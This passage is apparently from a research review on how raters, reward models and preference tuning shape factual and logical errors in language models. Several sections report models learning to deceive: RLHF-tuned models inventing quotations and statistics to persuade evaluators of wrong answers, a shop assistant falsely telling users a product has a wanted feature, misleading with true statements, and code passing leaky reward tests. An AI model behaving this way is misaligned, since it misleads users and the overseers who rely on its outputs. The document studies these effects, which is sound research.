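In the reply about Laika, for example, a rater who knows nothing about spaceflight can't tell that the launch date is wrong but could still notice that the conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow.

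Raters have little time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for overall quality, a median of over £13 an hour. The median worker therefore spent less than about 83 seconds reading the prompt, which might include a whole news article, and scoring both answers.

People also seldom look things up, even when it takes one click. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions and answers from a fictional AI model. Some of the answers included links to sources, but 189 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources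 may not explain the whole difference.

The premise about inferences is less certain, because even when the text may contain everything a rater needs to spot a contradiction, the rater still has to compare the right statements. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions seem to have made some participants less likely to agree, but the researchers did not plant them, so other differences between the questions might explain part of the gap.

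Some inferences also depend on knowledge that the text leaves out. A medical answer might go from a symptom to a diagnosis without stating the principle that connects them. Judging that step takes as much outside knowledge as checking a date. People tend to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they believe, so a rater who knows the diagnosis is right may never examine the reasoning.

### How much each error lowers a score

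Hosking and colleagues measured how much different kinds of error affect people's overall opinion of a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some taken from the datasets' human-written examples. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and was told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A separate group, which never saw the list of errors, scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the score. The table shows seven of the ten kinds, with frequencies averaged over the five sources of text.

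| Error | Share of texts marked | Points off the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant material | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.35 |
| Misreporting the request | 5.7% | 0.21 |
| Self-contradiction | 1.6% | 0.00 |

A refusal lowered scores nearly three times as much as a factual error. Raters may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and not minded much. Either way, a model trained on these scores would gain more by avoiding a refusal than by avoiding a falsehood. Misreporting the request, such as changing a figure when summarizing a supplied article, is also a factual error by the definitions used here, and it lowered scores even less.

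The zero for self-contradiction is less informative than it looks. Hosking and colleagues put the zeros down to rarity. They used lasso regression, which penalises every weight that isn't zero, so an error that seldom occurs needs a large effect to receive any weight at all. In the standard form of the method, for an error that occurs in a share *p* of texts and is unrelated to the other errors, the smallest effect that shows up is about

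penalty ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)].

That is about 0.65 points with the study's penalty of 0.01 and a share of 1.6%. The penalty also shrinks the figure for factual errors, but only by about 0.18 points, because they were more common. Self-contradictions could therefore have lowered scores more than factual errors did and still have received a weight of zero.

The workers' error marks partly reflect their general impression of an answer. As a check, the researchers paired some prompts with answers to different prompts. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves. Workers nevertheless marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them, perhaps because they had already decided that the answers were bad.

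Raters' judgments also depend on what they were asked to look for. The overall scores from workers who marked errors followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list.

### Errors in confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 of the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that the researchers had a stake in the study and so took the time to check carefully. Any difference between their marks and the crowd workers' probably reflects effort more than expertise.

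The table shows how often each group marked an error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Error | Marked by | Cautious wording | Normal wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Crowd | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| | Researchers | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |
| Misreporting the request | Crowd | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| | Researchers | 14.6% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
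| Self-contradiction | Crowd | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| | Researchers | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

As the wording became more assertive, the crowd marked fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. In assertive answers, the crowd marked errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which probably explains some of the increase in the researchers' counts, since a shorter answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

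The results for misreporting the request count against the argument that facts are harder to check. A rater can catch this kind of factual error by comparing the answer with the prompt, without knowing the subject. Yet with normal wording, the crowd marked only a third as many of these errors as the researchers did. People therefore miss false statements partly because they don't read closely, and finding a bad inference also requires close reading.

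Assertiveness had no significant effect on the crowd's judgements of self-contradiction. However, the researchers' percentages correspond to one self-contradiction for each of the three kinds of wording, which is far too few to reveal an effect. The result therefore doesn't show that a confident tone hides false statements but not bad reasoning. With normal wording, the crowd's rate was about an eighth of the researchers', so there is no sign that contradictions were easy to spot.

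The study also had no category for invalid inference, so workers couldn't mark a conclusion that didn't follow unless it also contradicted something. Summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides contain few arguments, and the models date from 2023. The study is good evidence that raters undervalue factual accuracy, but weak evidence about how they treat logic.

### Planting both kinds of error

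A fairer test would plant false statements and bad inferences in otherwise good answers and see which ones people find. Park, Deng and colleagues came closest in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a moral situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one of three planted flaws: an invented detail, a contradiction or a missing step. The researchers asked each person whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

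People reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reported one in only 39.4% of cases with a missing step, and in 15.5% of cases with no planted flaw.

Participants could check an invented detail against the picture and the description, so they needed no outside knowledge. They found these details about as often as contradictions, which suggests that whether people notice an error depends more on whether they need outside knowledge than on whether the error is factual or logical. If so, raters should miss more false statements than contradictions in answers about the wider world, but not in summaries of a document they have in front of them.

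The missing steps suggest that some logical errors are harder to notice than either. Leaving out a step can make a supported conclusion unsupported without anything on the page looking wrong. Park and colleagues point out that readers may fill the gap themselves if the step seems too obvious to mention. Readers may have been right to do so in some cases, and in those cases the omission was not a real logical error.

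A yes-or-no question also can't show whether people found the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that a judge may reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. They published sets of long answers in which experts marked the errors. Some correct reports in the moral scenarios were probably lucky too, since 15.5% of people reported an error in sound reasoning.

Here too, confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect was largest for missing steps, so a confident tone can apparently hide a gap in an argument as well as a false statement. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error. This looks like belief bias, but the researchers asked about errors first, so noticing an error may instead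 have made people disagree.

Many developers now use language models as raters, and there is more evidence about which errors these raters miss. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in answers and asked models to score the original and altered versions. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, gave both versions the same score for 54% of factual errors and 25% of reasoning errors. When the researchers supplied a correct answer for reference, it gave full marks to only 11% of answers with factual errors and 4% of those with reasoning errors.

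This fits the idea that judges miss false statements because they lack outside knowledge, which the reference answer supplies. But the "reasoning" errors were wrong calculations, miscopied numbers, wrong units, wrong formulas and wrong final answers. A judge can catch many of these by solving the problem itself, but it can't assess an argument about history or law that way. The difference was also smaller when GPT-4-Turbo compared the two versions side by side, as raters usually do in preference tuning. With the most effective instructions, it failed to choose the original in 42% of factual cases and 32% of reasoning cases.

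Newer judges do better but have similar weaknesses. Park and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their examples of flawed reasoning. Depending on the model, the models detected 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of invented details and 30–68% of missing steps. A prompt that described the possible kinds of error raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79%, with no more false alarms than a general prompt.

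### From ratings to rewards

A reward model usually gives each answer a score *r* and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>).

Suppose answers A and B are identical except that B contains an error. Raters notice the error with probability *d*. If they notice it, they choose A, and otherwise they choose at random. They will therefore prefer A with probability (1 + *d*)/2, and a reward model that fits their choices will score A higher by ln[(1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*)]. If raters notice 70% of contradictions but only 20% of false dates, a contradiction lowers the reward by 1.73 and a false date by 0.41. Tuning would then discourage contradictions about four times as strongly as false dates.

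A convincing error can even raise the reward. Suppose raters who don't notice that a statistic is invented choose the answer containing it 70% of the time. If only 20% of raters notice and choose the accurate answer instead, the accurate answer wins just 44% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the invented statistic higher. At least 29% of raters would have to notice for the accurate answer to win most comparisons. The same calculation applies to a persuasive but invalid argument.

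Developers build a reward model from a language model that already has its own knowledge and tendencies, so it doesn't simply reproduce its raters' blind spots. One of these tendencies may be to reward coherence. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the problem changed the scores relatively little. When one reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, its choices were right 66.5% of the time on average if it saw the problem and 66.1% if it didn't. Deleting steps from the solution or changing the numbers in the problem generally had a larger effect.

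Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is complete and consistent more than whether it is correct. If so, a solution that reasons consistently from a false premise could score well, while a contradiction or a missing step would lower the score. An invalid step might pass if it looked like the steps in good solutions. The tendency would therefore protect factual errors more than some kinds of logical error, but not all kinds. Part of the result also has a less worrying explanation. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers from the problem, so a reward model may lose little information when the problem is removed from its input. The researchers did not test factual claims, and their reward models had learned from labels of correctness rather than human preferences.

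Results from a broader benchmark don't show that reward models are generally weak on facts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models four answers to each question and scored how often they ranked the correct one highest, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows some of the leading systems.

| System | Type | Factual accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% | 77.6% |
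| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% | 85.2% |

All 15 purpose-built reward models among the top 21 systems scored higher on factual accuracy than on mathematics. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show that the models are better at spotting false statements than bad reasoning. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. A wrong answer in mathematics could also come from a misremembered formula as easily as from a faulty inference.

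Comparing systems on the same questions is safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model on mathematics and 9 points lower on factual accuracy, so which errors go undetected depends on the scorer. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that different training data helped with different subjects. Skill at mathematics depended mostly on the underlying language model, and reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights beat ones built on a Llama model with ten times as many. A developer could therefore discourage mainly factual errors or mainly mathematical ones without intending to.

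Developers can also correct for what raters cannot judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the preference formula based on how reliable a rater's choice is likely to be. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained the usual way.

But a better reward model does not always lead to a better language model. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to tune the same language model, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar results if they came from the same family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts. So a reward model that misses more factual errors won't necessarily produce a language model that makes more of them.

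## Models before and after preference tuning

Researchers have to test the same language model before and after preference tuning to find out whether raters' blind spots affect it. Tuning has made some models state many more falsehoods and others far fewer, depending largely on what the preferences rewarded. The few comparisons that also measured reasoning had mixed results.

### More convincing arguments for wrong answers

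Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing. In their main experiment, a model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on example answers and arguments. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models, either a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

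The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to 250 questions. The evaluators could read the passage, had three minutes for each answer, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
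| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

Evaluators approved 6.0 percentage points more answers after tuning with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points more with the general one, but tuning rarely made the model more accurate. After tuning with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. Because each question had only two options, the model gave the same wrong answer both times, so the difference in these figures must come from its arguments.

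Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the tuned model supported a wrong answer about academic journals with made-up quotations full of statistics. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Before tuning, the model had also often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After tuning, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its causal fallacies, which had been obvious, were subtle.

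These changes involve both factual and logical errors. Removing a self-contradiction removes a logical error, but an argument for a wrong answer must still contain a false premise or a faulty inference. If the tuned model mostly relied on false premises, RLHF replaced logical errors with factual ones, but if it mostly relied on subtle fallacies, RLHF only made its logical errors harder to see. The paper gives examples of both but no counts, so it doesn't show which was more common.

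As a control, the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer. It then chose correctly more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the reward models. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more persuasive. However, the control reward gave the model no incentive to argue well, and its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

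### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the main experiment's code and found a serious flaw. The model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage during RLHF. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the passage text, so they could score how an argument sounded but could not check it against the passage.

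A model in this position can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the tuned model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the full passages to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but again shortened the model's passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the full passages to the model and the reward model.

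Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because hurried human judges can't check a long text either. That is true of many raters, but a developer would normally at least let the model read the passage it is answering questions about. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what RLHF can do when neither the model nor the scorer has enough information to determine what is true, but not of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

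Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. A model that is right 72% of the time may still argue more persuasively when it is wrong, and no one has checked whether this one did. Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators accepted incorrect programs more often after tuning, up from 29.6% to 47.9%. The code for that experiment cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, a less severe version of the same flaw.

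### False claims in a simulated shop

An assistant may also make false claims about facts it has been given. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that helps users choose between three products in a simulated shop. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant also has data on the products' features. In different versions of the test, this data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it did not, or left the matter open. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told the user that the cheapest product had the feature.

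| What the assistant's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Every claim counted in the bottom row is a factual error. The claims in the middle row are unfounded, but some could be true by luck, so 84.5% is not a factual error rate.

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF had a larger effect when the assistant didn't know whether the product had the feature than when the table showed that the feature was missing. They compared the odds of a positive claim, which rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. Comparing rates gives the opposite order, because the rate of positive claims rose about fourfold in the first case and nearly sixfold in the second.

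The researchers also tried to find out whether RLHF had changed the model's information about the products or only what it said. They asked it a separate multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still identify the truth almost as well as before but was less inclined to report it. The sparse-fact explanation can't account for this, because the assistant's prompt contained the relevant fact. The result fits the unnoticed-error explanation much better, since a user who sees only prices can't tell that the claim is false.

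The shop setting especially encouraged claims without evidence, which rose by 55.6% there but by only 9.4% in a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios and 4.2% on political topics. A language model classified all these claims. Its labels matched the majority view of human judges 70–90% of the time, although the judges often disagreed with one another.

The study measured claims and rhetoric, not reasoning, so it doesn't show whether logical errors increased as well. It did find more "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering need not involve a factual or logical error by the model, because each statement is true and the reader draws the bad conclusion, so a count of errors in the assistant's text would miss the harm. The loss to the user associated with paltering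 also nearly doubled after RLHF.

### Preferences that reward accuracy

If preference tuning makes models less truthful because raters prefer some false answers, correcting those preferences should help. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested this with a version of DPO called F-DPO. They took pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also added answers with deliberately inserted falsehoods, for a total of 45,000 pairs.

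F-DPO differs from ordinary DPO in two ways. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also pushes the model harder on pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual.

The extra push works through a quantity *m*, which measures how far tuning has already shifted the model towards the preferred answer:

*m* = ln(preferred ÷ rejected, now) − ln(preferred ÷ rejected, before tuning),

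where "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. In ordinary DPO, the strength of the push is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>*βm*</sup>),

where *β* is a constant that the developer sets. The push therefore weakens as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. For the pairs that matter for factuality, F-DPO replaces *m* with *m* − *λ*, and the researchers set *λ* to 100 in their main experiments. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and *m* has reached 20. Ordinary DPO would then push at about 12% of full strength, while F-DPO would still push at nearly 100%.

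The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, which the researchers call the hallucination rate.

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
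| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six and raised it slightly in the other, Gemma 2 2B. Chaduvula and colleagues call the starting versions "base models", but their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions. The results therefore show the effect of an additional round of preference tuning, not of the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant.

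Both methods train the model to favour one answer over another, but they often changed the hallucination rate in opposite directions. The effect of preference tuning on truthfulness therefore depends on whether the training signal includes information about which answers are true.

The clearest evidence comes from swapping the mislabelled pairs and otherwise using ordinary DPO. This lowered the hallucination rate in all five models tested this way, so better labels helped even when the method stayed the same. But the effect was sometimes small. In Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the stronger push alone reduced it to 15.0% and the two together reduced it to 8.4%. The push uses the factuality labels but also changes the training formula, so some of the reduction is due to the formula.

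Ordinary DPO may also look worse here than it would in normal use. The researchers balanced the dataset across combinations of factual and hallucinated answers, which could have made pairs that favour the hallucinated answer unusually common. Because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, a model could also score well by learning the grader's mistakes, though the grader's scores correlated strongly with human scores on a sample (0.8).

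The TruthfulQA test doesn't depend on the same grader. When Qwen2.5-14B had to pick the one true answer from a list that included common misconceptions, it was right 50.0% of the time before the extra tuning, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. So preference tuning can make a model less likely to repeat misconceptions from its training text if the preferences favour the truth. *Mask-DPO* (2025) also uses preference tuning to reduce hallucination, with finer labels that mark which parts of an answer are false.

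One could correct preferences for logic in the same way, by labelling whether each answer's conclusions follow. Chaduvula and colleagues labelled only factuality, so their results don't show whether the tuned models reasoned better or worse.

### Confidence after tuning

Tuning can also change a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4, the best-known early example, lost some of its calibration in training after pretraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that such losses persist because developers optimise for accuracy and seldom measure calibration.

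Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The study grouped the models' predictions by confidence to measure calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.20.

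The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, rising to 0.22 when the researchers put the questions in the chat format that users normally see. The tuned models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Qwen3 4B, for example, went from 67.7% to 73.0% correct while its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that tuned models were less well calibrated than their base versions in every language tested.

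The chat format seems to matter because models are overconfident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure used, when the answer was presented as the model's own.

These comparisons cover everything that developers did after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer by testing three successive versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version that was also trained with DPO was much less so.

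Confidence was measured by asking a model each question 50 times and finding the share of replies that gave its most common answer. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" made up 35 of the 50 replies, the model was 70% confident in Paris. This method can test calibration on open-ended questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between the versions to their training objectives. Fine-tuning on example answers rewards accurate probabilities, as pretraining does. DPO and reinforcement learning don't, so their objectives do not, in general, favor calibrated models. Under this theory, these methods can damage calibration but don't necessarily do so.

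Across more than 650 tests of various models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that many tuned models were poorly calibrated on mathematics as well as trivia, usually because they were overconfident. With chain of thought, even base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although many individual attempts gave a different one. The researchers checked only final answers, so they did not measure whether models were more confident in false premises or in bad inferences.

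A miscalibrated model can have an error rate below Kalai and colleagues' lower bound, for example by declining to answer when it is unsure. In these results, however, tuned models were more often miscalibrated because they were too confident.

### Reasoning and recall in the same model

A few studies measured how preference tuning changed both a model's reasoning and its factual accuracy. The most detailed figures come from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested the Olmo 3 models after fine-tuning on example answers and again after DPO. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models do not. The table compares ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with PopQA, which tests recall of facts about people, places and works. The last column is calculated from their scores.

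| Model | Logic puzzles solved | Recall questions answered correctly | Reduction in failures (logic, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 32B | 30.6% to 51.1% | 23.7% to 28.5% | 30%, 6% |
| Instruct 7B | 18.0% to 28.4% | 16.5% to 20.7% | 13%, 5% |
| Think 32B | 70.5% to 74.5% | 33.1% to 37.0% | 14%, 6% |
| Think 7B | 57.9% to 60.6% | 20.8% to 24.7% | 6%, 5% |

DPO improved logic puzzle and recall scores in all four models, by more than the usual variation between runs. It reduced logic puzzle failures by a larger proportion than recall failures, although the difference was small for Think 7B. If these failures were a good measure of errors, factual errors would make up a larger share of the total after DPO.

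These scores are only a rough measure of error. A wrong solution to a puzzle may contain one bad inference or ten, and the score doesn't show which. On PopQA, answering "I don't know" counts as a failure, just as naming the wrong person does. A model that guessed more often could therefore get more answers right and still make more false statements. The pattern was also less clear on other tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, DPO raised the Instruct models' scores by 13 to 18 points but barely changed those of the Think models.

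These preferences came from language models rather than human raters. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The smaller model was much worse at reasoning, so the pairs gave the model in training many examples of better and worse reasoning. For the Instruct models, they also used pairs that a language model had judged. The results show that DPO can improve reasoning, but they provide little evidence about what happens when people overlook bad arguments.

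The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred one. Fine-tuning an early version of Think 7B further on the preferred answers alone lowered its score on the logic puzzles from 56.5% to 49.8%, while DPO on the same answers paired with the worse ones raised it to 60.9%. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly found that, with answers from a much weaker model, fine-tuning on the preferred answers made reasoning worse and DPO on the pairs made it better.

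*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) added a layer to language models and trained it on preferences. As the models followed those preferences more closely, their reasoning got slightly worse while their TruthfulQA results improved. The paper suggests this was because the preference data rewarded honesty. In the Olmo 3 experiment, by contrast, DPO reduced failures on the logic puzzles by a larger proportion than failures of recall, and the preference pairs came largely from models that differed greatly in reasoning ability. Both results fit the idea that preference tuning reduces whichever kind of error its preferences penalise, though other differences between the experiments could also explain them.

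## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not use raters' preferences, so it shows what changes when the reward depends on correctness. It generally makes models better at mathematics and programming. Its effect on factual errors is disputed, partly because the usual reward gives no credit for answering "I don't know".

### What a machine can check

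A computer can check a sum by redoing it, and a formal proof using only the proof and the rules of logic. It needs a source that contains the date of Laika's launch to check that date. Developers can therefore generate almost unlimited arithmetic and logic problems, but they can ask factual questions only where someone has recorded the answers.

A reward for a correct derivation may also strengthen a method that works on other problems, whereas a model has to learn facts such as birthdays one by one. Both differences suggest that this stage should reduce logical errors more than factual ones.

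Programs are harder to check than sums because a wrong program can still pass its tests. In one training run in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.82% of rewarded outputs passed the tests used for the reward but failed stricter checks. An audit of 2,821 such outputs confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Others may have failed only because a stricter test was faulty or ran out of time.

Models now produce major proofs that computers have checked in full. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. OpenAI also wrote its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean, according to the blog Computational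 Complexity (2026).

Software confirmed that Alpöge's Lean proof was valid and that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, but experts still had to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) likewise explains, alongside the machine checks, why the formal theorems mean what they should.

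These proofs are weak evidence about error rates in ordinary prose. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so an accepted proof contains none, even if the model wrote many before reaching it. Answers about history or medicine aren't filtered this way, and most of their claims and inferences aren't in a form Lean could check.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argued that benchmark scoring rewards guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Several of the ten test mathematics or programming, so the incentive to guess isn't confined to facts. The argument applies equally to training with binary grading, which gives a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

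They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what happens to a guess that has a 40% chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score |
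|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 |

With a target of 0.75, for example, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

GRPO, a common training method, discourages admissions of ignorance as much as wrong answers when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model gives two correct guesses, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25. Each correct guess is then 0.75 above the average, and each of the other replies is 0.25 below it.

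If all eight replies are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues similarly that, with binary rewards in general, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it towards the right one.

Rewarding "I don't know" also risks teaching a model to stop trying. If the reward is *b* for "I don't know" and *r* for a correct answer, and the model is right with probability *p*, then trying gives a higher average reward only when *pr* > *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* on school mathematics, with a model that got about 70% of its answers right. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the rule predicts that such a model will learn to stop trying when the reward for "I don't know" is above about 0.7. However, none of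 the models they trained with a reward above that threshold stopped trying.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce a bad argument. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option in a question about magnets after claiming that two facing south poles attract. The paper classifies this as "logical inconsistency", but the model had misread the picture as showing a north pole facing a south pole, which is a factual error.

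*FAPO* (2025) found that at the start of training, 20–40% of the correct answers from various models came from flawed reasoning. The share fell substantially as training went on, even though flawed and sound solutions earned the same reward.

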